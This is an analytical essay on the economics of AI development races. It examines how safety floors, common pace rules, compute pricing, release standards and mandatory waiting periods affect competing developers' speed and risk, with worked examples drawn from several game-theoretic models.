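If teams know only their own capability, weak teams sit at the floor and strong ones go beyond it. Take two teams with an enmity of 1. Without a floor, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. With a floor of f, a team with a capability of f or less chooses f, and a stronger team chooses

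c / 2 + f² / (2c)

With a safety floor of 0.3, a team with a capability of 0.5 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.34, which is above the minimum. Even a team with a capability of 1 goes up, from 0.5 to 0.545. The floor stops weak teams from improving their scores by taking more risk, so the possible scores are more spread out. Cutting safety slightly then moves a team past fewer possible rivals, so strong teams have less reason to do it.

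The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.

| What each team knows | No floor | Floor of 0.3 | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 59% | 38% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 38% | 14% |

Knowing everyone's capability is as dangerous as any condition in the table when there is no safety floor, but it becomes the safest condition with a floor of 0.3. A leader that knows the size of its lead and that the laggard can't go below 0.3 can turn the whole lead into safety. A leader that doesn't know its position holds some of its lead back as a precaution. This suggests that disclosing capabilities and requiring a minimum of safety work better together than separately, at least when the better score reliably wins.

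### Where the model could mislead

In the original model, evenly matched rivals take no precautions because the tiniest advantage wins the race. They are more careful in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, where luck also affects the outcome and a parameter called decisiveness measures how reliably the higher score wins. At a decisiveness of 10, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 73 percent of the time, and two evenly matched rivals with an enmity of 0.5 would each choose a safety level of 0.4 without any rule. A required minimum of 0.3 would therefore not affect them, while a minimum of 0.6 would raise both to exactly 0.6. So luck raises the safety level that evenly matched rivals choose voluntarily, but it doesn't make them exceed a minimum set above that level.

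The original model also counts only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both teams tested dangerous systems. This makes the race more dangerous, because each team bears the cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. If teams know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 1, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each team chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted. The reduction is smaller if the original level would have been above 1. A required minimum matters more when the loser's safety counts, and it has to cover developers who are unlikely to win.

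In the model, each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond, so one might stay above the minimum for as long as the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can change their speed at any time, and finds that they may restrain each other if the danger is great enough. But in one equilibrium, the firm that is ahead can pause while the one behind races to catch up.

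The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which uses the model to study a promise to share AI profits, notes that this might fit a disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology. If the disaster hurt only the winner, the loser would always get 1 − e, and the leader in the running example could choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Laggards would have less reason to take risks, because they could avoid the disaster by losing, which they can't do when it hurts everyone.

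Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that developers could be more careful if the shared disaster were worse. Their model has two states that either race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth nothing, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. In one of their settings, the frontrunner pauses even against a racing rival if a catastrophe is at least 1.35 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard doesn't pause until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, so between those values the frontrunner pauses alone.

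Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model of a race already under way, players decide when to deploy a dangerous system. Each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so its size cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting, and a worse catastrophe does not deter them from deploying.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers may exceed the required minimum or stay at it. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C, the enmity is 1 / (1 + C), so a worse disaster means a lower enmity. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If C is 4, the enmity is 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose total safety. Level rivals have a lead of 0, so lowering the enmity doesn't make them safer. Unless luck plays a part, they stay at the required minimum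 however bad the disaster would be.

The equal-cost argument depends most on the assumption that teams can't change their capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) objects that developers buy capability in markets for talent and computing power. Suppose teams could buy some before choosing how safe to be. Without a floor, being slightly ahead is worth almost nothing, because two nearly level teams cut their safety almost to zero and probably cause a disaster. With a floor of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the team slightly ahead gets about 0.3 and the one slightly behind about 0.15. With a floor of 0.8, they get 0.8 and 0.4. As in the two-firm example, a safer race makes being ahead worth more, so teams would pay more for the chips and researchers that give them a narrow lead.

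## The speed that a safety floor leaves free

A developer that meets a safety floor can sell the rest of its compute to customers or use it for research that makes its systems more capable. Gan models this choice to find out how much faster competing firms go than they would under a common pace rule, which limits how fast every developer can advance capabilities.

Gan's model fixes safety effort at the same level for every firm, so none can get ahead by skimping. The firms still race, although the equal-cost argument implies they should stop, and they race faster when a rule makes all of them do more safety work. This finding depends on where a firm can find extra compute, and models that treat compute differently produce different results.

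### Compute, knowledge and danger

Three firms each own compute that doubles every six months, and each firm divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the starting scenario, which Gan calls full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent.

The model follows the firms through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Progress accelerates because stronger systems do research faster, so the firms get halfway up the capability index only after about 15 months. Research compute has diminishing returns, and a firm needs four times as much to go twice as fast. A firm that cut its research share from 50 to 25 percent would therefore finish in 22.1 months, only about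 four months later.

The danger is a loss of human control over AI, and it has two sources. Using a capable system adds hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds hazard with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. A year of it at the 5 percent share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

A firm that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects into the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up over the takeoff period). At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay removes just under 11 points of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6, where a point is 0.01. The value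 of a month is therefore about 8.3 points, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month.

### What a firm needs before it will slow down

A firm's payoff in this model resembles the one in the two-firm example:

payoff = (p × W + B) × chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late

W is again the prize, p the firm's chance of winning it and B what it gets either way. p depends on arrival dates through a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much being early counts. At κ = 0 the winner is random regardless of speed, and at a very high κ the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a firm that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

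Suppose W is 3 and B is 1, the ratio Gan uses. Three level firms each expect a payoff of 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2. If one finishes a month earlier than planned, it receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at Gan's monthly discount rate, r. Its chance of winning the prize also rises by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. That is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. The total gain is 2.75 percent.

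Against this it sets the danger. But the firm runs only one of three frontiers, so slowing down by itself removes only a third of the hazard that the industry would remove by slowing down together. The firm therefore accepts a month of delay only when a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For N firms it is

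Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to win, W / (W + N × B), which is one half here. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent.

If one rule sets the research share for all three firms and they all arrive a month later, nobody's odds of the prize change, and the firms together avoid the whole hazard. Delay then lowers their payoffs only through discounting, so the hurdle is the discount rate r, or 0.25 percent. Racing firms need 33 times as much safety in return for a month of delay as firms under a common rule. Under the rule that maximises their joint profits, the firms cut research to 0.06 percent of compute, the takeoff period stretches from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

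The racing hurdle does not depend on the size of the safety share. An equal floor, like an equal delay, leaves the gaps between the firms' arrival dates unchanged, so it does not change what a firm gains by being a month ahead. Nor does it affect the discount rate, the prize or the number of firms. It changes only the other side of the comparison, the value of a month of delay. That value usually falls, because the more the firms already know about safety, the less hazard remains for a month of delay to remove.

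### A 25 percent floor

Gan tests this by raising every firm's safety share and calculating how much research the firms then choose. The table shows the results. The fourth column, which is not in Gan's paper, applies the paper's formulas to firms that keep research at 50 percent.

| Safety share of every firm | Research share that racing firms choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research stayed at 50 percent | Chance under the common pace rule |
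|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

When a quarter of compute goes to safety and half to research, a month is worth about 6.3 percent by the formulas. The hurdle is still 8.3 percent, so every firm speeds up. Under a 25 percent safety floor, the firms put all their remaining compute into research and serve no customers, and the takeoff period shortens from 18 months to a little under 16. This is an example of offsetting, in which firms respond to a safety requirement by going faster or taking more risk in ways the rule does not cover.

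Faster racing cancels only part of the floor's safety benefit. The 25 percent floor cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, and would have cut it by 29 if the firms had not sped up. Gan finds losses of a similar size when safety research becomes more productive and the firms' safety share stays at 5 percent. If each month of safety research is a quarter more productive, racing firms raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged pace. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. So a floor still delivers most of the safety benefit it could, but it speeds up the race instead of ending it.

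The 4.1 percent in the last column is of limited use as a comparison because it comes from a rule that nearly halts capability research for years, which few governments would adopt. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. It limits research to 7.7 percent of compute and, with safety at 5 percent, leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A 25 percent floor without any pace rule does almost as well. By the same formulas, combining that floor with the 7.7 percent cap on research would lower the chance to about 16 percent.

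### When more safety slows the race

Whether firms offset improvements in safety research by racing faster depends on the starting point. Gan also looks at a scenario in which safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline. There the firms race as fast as they can, putting 95 percent of compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent. When the productivity of safety research rises from that level to the baseline, the research share falls to 50 percent. Further improvements push it up again.

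Waiting is worth most at intermediate levels of safety progress. If a firm learns almost nothing from safety research, waiting only leaves it exposed for longer, so it has little reason to slow down. If safety research has already removed most of the hazard, the firm gains little by waiting. For firms that put half their compute into research, Gan's baseline happens to lie near the level where waiting is worth most.

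A higher safety share, like more productive safety research, makes knowledge build up faster. In the less productive world, a floor of about 14 percent would bring learning up to its baseline rate. By the model's logic, the firms would then cut research from 95 to 50 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 89 to 75 percent. A safety floor would slow the race there, even though it doesn't limit speed directly. Whether real developers are on the rising or the falling side of the curve depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

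Fudenberg and Koh also find that safety progress can encourage restraint. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Faster safety progress widens the range of conditions under which two firms can pace themselves in equilibrium and narrows the range under which they race. But it never rules out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Firms that pace themselves move exactly as fast as safety does, so they too speed up when safety progress does, but without adding to the danger.

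### The prize and the shared danger

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both raise the racing hurdle above the hurdle under a common rule, and a safety floor removes neither. Gan tries to measure how much of the racing comes from each, but the answer depends on which force one removes first.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each firm still counted only a third of the hazard it added, the firms would put 0.33 percent of compute into research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each firm instead counted all of the hazard it added but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall only to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes about 65 percent of the gap.

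The order matters because the effects of the prize and the externality multiply. A firm that counts a third of the hazard treats every private gain from speed as if it were three times as large, so a prize worth 2.5 percent a month to the firm has the effect of one worth 7.5 percent.

These percentages also depend on how dangerous the takeoff is. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if one removes it first, 20 percent if one removes it second, and 44 percent on average. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no contest is needed to explain why firms put half their compute into research, because the value of a month is so low that impatience and the externality alone would push them at least that far.

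That last case is plausible. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise them. If the estimates are close to right, firms would keep racing under either a safety floor or a policy that removed the prize for leading.

### What the numbers can support

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based its figures on judgment. Gan also uses that example's figure for the effect of a safety regime to set the productivity of safety research. Gan assumes that racing firms put half their compute into research and chooses κ to produce that result. The 7.5 percent a month is therefore how powerful the prize would have to be to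 explain racing at that speed, given the other assumptions, and the model cannot show that the prize is that powerful.

Small errors in the contest's assumed sensitivity to arrival dates would matter. If the contest were half as sensitive, firms would put 8 percent of compute into research, the takeoff would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as sensitive, firms would put 95 percent into research. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads firms to put 50 percent into research.

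Gan lists other limits. Each firm picks one research share for the whole period and cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. Compute grows at a fixed rate, so firms can't buy more. Knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, though in reality a larger company with the same share would probably learn more. Gan checked numerically that the reported outcomes are equilibria, but did not prove that they are the only ones. The model also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff period.

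The limitation that matters most for the equal-cost argument is that customers' payments do not enter the firms' payoffs, so a firm in the model loses nothing by taking compute away from customers. This explains why Gan fixes safety effort instead of letting firms choose it. If firms could choose, they would move compute from customers to safety, and the temptation to skimp on safety, which the equal-cost argument is about, would never arise. It also explains why firms can raise research to 75 percent of compute under a 25 percent safety floor. A company that needs revenue to cover its expenses would not cut off every customer to do this. Gan's figure for offsetting is best read as what happens when research can expand at no cost.

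### One pool for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides all its scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom".

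The policies in their abstract are consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry into the race. A required safety share is not among them, so what follows is an inference from their set-up, not a result they report.

Suppose each firm has 100 units of resources and would put 80 into speed and 20 into safety. A safety floor of 50 leaves 50 for speed. Every firm has to make the same cut, so all of them slow down and none falls behind. They cannot offset the floor by speeding up, because it has taken the resources they would need. In this case the safety floor is in effect a limit on speed, and the equal-cost argument holds for speed as well as for safety.

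Bueno de Mesquita makes a version of that argument himself in his university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), where he suggests that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". He and his colleagues also find that beyond a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A firm in that position would welcome a rule that slowed every firm, including itself.

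A fixed pool of resources is a reasonable assumption for a single month but a poor one for several years. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. If the firm in the example had to cut its speed resources from 80 to 50, and its total doubled at that rate, its speed resources would be back at 80 after about four months. It would reach every later level of research compute about four months later than it would have without the rule. A floor set as a share of compute therefore delays the race by an amount that depends on how fast compute is growing, and the firms then speed up as before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether they also raise the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

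### When firms can buy more compute

Companies can also buy or rent more chips. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager build this into *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where each firm buys as much compute as it likes at a given price and splits it between safety and performance. Two equations describe what the compute produces, with A and K as constants:

performance = K × (performance compute)^β

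safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 is an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems get stronger. At θ = 0, a strong system is as easy to make safe as a weak one.

Jensen and colleagues model a rise in the price of compute for all firms, an equal cost unrelated to safety. Firms respond by buying less compute for both safety and performance. If the firms are identical, the race becomes safer when θ is greater than α / β and more dangerous when θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and a firm halves both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its safety score rises by 19 percent, because its weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the score falls by 16 percent, because the loss of safety compute matters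 more. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and checked their claims at many combinations of values, but did not prove them.

Making costs equal can also do harm when firms start out unequal. If safety gets much harder as systems improve, cheaper compute for the weaker firm brings it closer to the leader, and both cut corners. Cheaper compute for the leader eases the pressure on it to do so. Helping a firm that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can also backfire, because the rival takes more risks to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone is not very promising and that discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably do much better.

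Their paper has no safety floor, but one is easy to add when θ is 0. Suppose a rule tells two identical firms how much compute to spend on safety. Each then buys an amount of performance compute equal to

β × (chance that neither firm causes a disaster) / (4 × price of compute)

The required safety compute does not directly reduce the compute a firm buys for performance, because the firm buys it on top. But the floor raises the chance of avoiding disaster, which makes the prize worth more. If each firm's own chance goes from 70 to 90 percent, the chance that neither causes a disaster goes from 49 to 81 percent, and each firm buys 65 percent more compute for performance. Offsetting is then stronger than in Gan's baseline, where the firms could add at most the 45 percent of compute that had gone to customers.

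When θ is above 0, it matters whether a floor requires a certain amount of safety work or a certain level of safety. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, a firm that doubles its system's performance needs four times as much safety compute to stay at the same level of safety. A floor on the level of safety therefore makes every gain in capability more expensive, so firms pursue fewer of them, while a floor on the amount of safety work doesn't add this cost. Most practical proposals called safety floors, such as a share of compute, a number of months of testing or a list of required evaluations, regulate the amount of work. Regulators find amounts easier to check than levels of safety, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

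### Whose compute pays for the floor

In all three models, how much a floor slows the race depends on where the extra safety compute comes from. The next table applies Gan's formulas to the 25 percent floor and varies what the firms give up to meet it. The second row is Gan's racing result, and the last three are calculations from the same formulas with an assumed response by the firms.

| How firms find the extra 20 points for safety | Research | Customers | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
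|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 50% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| From customers, and research also expands | 75% | 0% | 16 months | 54% |
| All from customers | 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| From both in proportion | 39% | 36% | 19 months | 41% |
| All from research | 30% | 45% | 21 months | 36% |

Even in the last row, where the whole burden falls on capability research, the takeoff period lasts only three months longer, because research has diminishing returns and compute keeps growing while the firm works. Wherever the burden falls, the floor does much more by adding to safety knowledge than by slowing anyone down.

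The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies the choice between customers and research directly, with one developer and no race. A regulator decides how the developer divides its compute, and tries to reduce the danger without taking too much from customers or delaying any capability by more than a year. When the compute for extra safety work comes from customers, every capability arrives on its original date. In one case the regulator lets customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the takeoff period and concentrates the safety work early, since knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without slowing research. But research keeps its old share of compute in that case because the regulator fixes it, which a plain safety floor would not do.

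A competing firm's choice depends on how much it earns from customers compared with what it expects to gain from getting ahead. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, and Gan assumes that an extra unit of compute for customers is worth more when they have less of it. A firm that relies on this revenue would take some of the compute it needs for safety from research, which would slow the race. A firm that expects the prize to be much larger than today's revenue would protect research and let its customers wait, at least while investors are willing to cover the lost revenue.

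Some evidence suggests that developers can take less compute from customers than Gan's racing model assumes. The companion paper cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That leaves at most 27 percent for customers, against 45 percent in the scenario. If that developer had to move 20 points of compute into safety and took them all from customers, research could take at most 7 more points from them. The same paper quotes Anthropic as describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand for it has exceeded capacity. While that lasts, a firm cannot quickly meet a safety floor by buying more compute, so it has to take the compute from customers or research.

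Over a few years firms can order more chips, so a safety floor would slow them only if it grew with their capability. A floor set as a fixed share of compute does grow with a firm's size, but it takes the same fraction from every firm, and each can still spend whatever it raises on going faster.

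## Release dates and minimum standards

A developer that has divided up its compute still has to decide when to release what it builds. Waiting gives it a better system, but releasing first may win customers who then stay. Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game. In the simplest version, only development time improves a system, so a minimum standard for released systems also sets an earliest release date and completely prevents premature release. The standard is less effective if companies can spend money to develop faster.

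### A race to release first

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the preemption game to AI in a preprint that is marked preliminary and has not been through peer review. Two firms start work at the same moment, and the quality of each firm's system depends only on t, the time spent on development:

quality = 1 − e^(−t)

Qi doesn't name the unit of time, but calling it a year makes the numbers easier to read. Quality is then 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two. A firm that releases at time t gets

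payoff = share × e^(−0.1t) × quality

where e^(−0.1t) discounts later income by about 10 percent a year. The first firm to release keeps a share α of the market for good, and the second gets 1 − α. If they release together, each gets half.

A firm with no rival delays release as long as its system is improving by more than 10 percent a year. It releases after 2.40 years, when quality is 0.91 and the whole market is worth 0.715 to the firm.

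Now suppose there are two firms and α is 0.7. If both wait 2.40 years, each gets half of 0.715, or 0.358. But either could release a day earlier and get almost 0.501. Its rival would then want to release a day before that, and so on. The unravelling stops when leading is worth no more than following. Once a rival has released, the follower has no reason to hurry. It waits the full 2.40 years and gets 0.3 × 0.715, which is 0.215. So the first release comes when

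0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.215

This gives a time of 0.38 years. The table shows how the date depends on the first firm's share.

| First firm's share | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.143 |

Even a modest advantage for the first firm to release brings the release date forward a lot, and more rivals bring it forward further. If the first of three firms still gets a 0.7 share and the other two split the rest, the first release comes after 0.17 years. Qi concludes that AI systems would be safer at release if there were fewer developers, but this assumes that the leader's share stays the same however many rivals it has.

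### What the second firm does

The payoffs in Qi's model imply that one firm releases early with a poor system and the other releases about two years later with a good one. Qi says that both firms release at 0.38 years, but each would then get only 0.153, and either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 years.

That is the usual outcome of such games when there are two players. Qi adapts the method of Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), which showed that the threat of preemption leaves two firms with equal payoffs, as it does here. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. This can't happen in Qi's model, because releasing a moment earlier permanently raises a firm's share from a half to α.

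The correction affects how to read the evidence Qi cites. Qi treats the release of four leading models in November 2025, by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as a striking confirmation that rivals release together. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) studies firms deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. It shows that two firms never adopt at the same time, but that adoptions can coincide when there are three or more firms, because the race to be second rather than third may be so intense that no firm gains by adopting even earlier to be briefly alone in the market. Four releases in one month are therefore compatible with preemption. In Qi's version, though, one firm would release early and the other three would wait 2.40 years.

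The fixed market share is also questionable. Under this assumption, a second firm with a quality of 0.91 gets only 30 percent of the market against a rival with a quality of 0.32. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, let profits depend on the difference in quality instead. If customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm enters early and earns monopoly profits for a while, while the other keeps developing and ends up earning more, so neither firm rushes to release first. If early customers are locked in, firms again have a reason to race. Qi's results apply to markets with this kind of lock-in, where a release standard is most needed.

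### A floor that is also a speed limit

In Qi's example, a released system does harm equal to (1 − quality)². Firms ignore this harm, so even a firm without rivals releases its system slightly too soon. The best release time for society is 2.64 years, when quality is 0.93.

Suppose a regulator bans the release of any system with a quality below 0.93. Neither firm can release before 2.64 years, and neither gains by waiting longer, so both release then. Each gets 0.357, compared with 0.215 without the standard. The equal-cost argument works here for speed as well as safety, and both firms should want the rule.

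Each firm still has an incentive to release first, since releasing a day early would raise its payoff from 0.357 to almost 0.5. But neither firm can do so, because reaching 0.93 takes 2.64 years of development and both started at the same time.

Qi also claims that any standard between the quality of the first release without a rule and the socially best quality makes society better off. That holds if both firms would otherwise release early, but if the second firm would have waited, a low standard can make society worse off. The next table is calculated from Qi's formulas with α at 0.7. It uses Qi's measure of net benefit, which is the discounted value of each system to half the market minus the harm the system does.

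| Required quality | Quality of first release | Quality of second release | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

With a minimum standard of 0.50, a firm gets 0.233 by releasing alongside its rival and 0.215 by waiting. The second firm therefore stops waiting and releases a system of quality 0.50 instead of 0.91. The loss is small and occurs only with standards between about 0.46 and 0.52, but it shows that a minimum standard can lower the quality of the better firm's system towards that minimum.

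A tax equal to the harm does less than a good standard. It moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years and closes 54 percent of the gap in net benefit between having no rule and releasing on the best date. This percentage is about the same whether or not the second firm waits. The tax makes each firm pay for the damage but does not change the extra market share a firm gains by releasing first. Qi therefore suggests combining the tax with a standard.

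Writing the standard is harder than it appears in the model. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to produce technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may serve only as a delay.

### Waiting periods

Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes systems worse. Suppose a firm must announce that its system is finished, freeze it, and wait before releasing it. Regulators do this with drugs, which companies can't reformulate during review. Qi argues that firms would still release at 0.38 years, so with a wait of 0.19 years they would freeze their systems at 0.19 years and release them with a quality of 0.17 instead of 0.32.

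This does not follow from the model. The wait postpones the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. The payoffs are still equal when the first firm freezes its system at 0.38 years, so the incentive to hurry is unchanged. Quality stays at 0.32, and release moves to 0.57 years. The delay cancels out in Qi's own proof but reappears in the conclusion.

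A frozen wait can still lower quality when a firm has to beat a release date that the rule doesn't affect. Suppose a foreign rival that is exempt from the rule will release after one year regardless of what the firm does. Without a wait, the firm could release just before the rival with a quality of 0.63. With a six-month wait, it would have to freeze its system at six months, when quality is 0.39. It would still choose to go first, because its payoff would be 0.249, compared with 0.204 for following. Freezing also prevents a firm from fixing flaws it discovers during the wait, which matters more when the firm can't predict how its system will turn out.

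Qi expects quality to rise if firms are allowed to keep improving their systems during the wait. But a firm could then announce a system long before it was ready and keep developing it during the wait. The rule would have an effect only if the wait was longer than the time the firm would have spent on development anyway.

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to complete a filing and pass a security assessment before launch. Qi gives this as a real example of a frozen wait, but has no data on whether the requirement has lowered quality there.

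### Buying speed

Qi's standard controls speed because the firms can't develop faster. Dutta and colleagues made the same simplification and left the case where firms choose their rate of improvement to future work. Firms with that choice could meet the standard of 0.93 sooner by developing faster.

Suppose either firm can double its development speed at a cost of 0.1, and that α is 0.7. If neither does, each gets 0.357. If one firm does it alone, it gets about 0.47 and its rival gets 0.21. If both do it, each gets 0.31. Each firm does better by doubling whatever its rival does, so both double and end up worse off than if neither had. They pass the standard after 1.32 years instead of 2.64.

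Quality under the standard is still 0.93, and customers get the promised system sooner. This is an improvement by Qi's measure, because only low quality does harm in the model. It is a loss if fast development is itself dangerous, as in Gan's model, where racing leaves less time to learn about safety. A regulator who adopted the standard to slow the race would instead have shifted it from releasing early to developing quickly.

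### When safety and quality come apart

Qi also assumes that harm falls steadily as quality rises and that a perfect system causes none. This fits harms such as wrong answers to customers, but the harm a system could do by breaking into computers may grow as it gets better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* allows that stronger systems may be harder to make safe. If they are, a standard that measures general quality could require firms to make a system more dangerous before they may sell it.

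A regulator could set the standard for safety alone. Suppose that meeting it takes 2.64 years of safety work and that customers pay only for performance, which improves as quality did before. If firms can work on safety and performance at the same time, performance is 0.93 by the time the system is safe enough, and the standard stops the race as it did in Qi's model. If they have to do one after the other, the safety work only delays every firm equally. The first firm spends 0.38 years on performance and releases a safe system that performs badly. Safety work therefore restrains the race better when firms do it alongside other development than when it is a separate stage at the end, even if both make the system equally safe.

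### Waiting to learn from a rival

Firms in Qi's model know exactly how good their systems are. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) instead assume that a firm can't be sure its system is safe until people use it. They find that competition can make firms release too early or too late.

The model has two firms and two periods. A firm with a safe system earns 1 in each period that it has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in its first period of use, and its maker pays damages and then withdraws it. A firm that waits to release its system spends the first period testing it. If the system is unsafe, the tests have some chance of revealing that. The two systems are more likely to share a flaw if the firms build them in similar ways. If a firm releases a safe system in the first period and its rival enters the market in the second, the first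 firm keeps more than half the market.

In an example calculated from their formulas, each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, damages are 10, tests are perfect, both systems are safe or neither is, and a firm that releases first keeps 80 percent of the market. Releasing at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 in the first period, so the firms together do best if both wait and test, which gives each 0.45. But a firm that releases alone gets 0.62 and leaves its rival 0.18, and if both release at once each gets 0.40. Each firm therefore does better by releasing at once whatever the other does, so both release. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

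Whether firms race depends on the market share of the firm that releases first. Above 61 percent, releasing at once is better whatever the rival does. Below 56 percent, both firms wait. Between 56 and 61 percent, each firm releases if it expects the other to and waits if it doesn't. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in this range to the fear of missing out, and find that this fear greatly widens the conditions under which a race can happen. Firms with similar technology are more likely to race, because two safe systems will later share the market, which makes the early firm's advantage worth having.

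Better tests don't end the race by themselves. If the tests in the example caught only 80 percent of unsafe systems, the firms would earn most by both releasing at once. With perfect tests, both firms would earn more if both waited, but each still releases. A rule requiring testing before release would then raise each firm's payoff from 0.40 to 0.45. The firms choose only whether to release in this model, so they would have no other way to race under such a rule.

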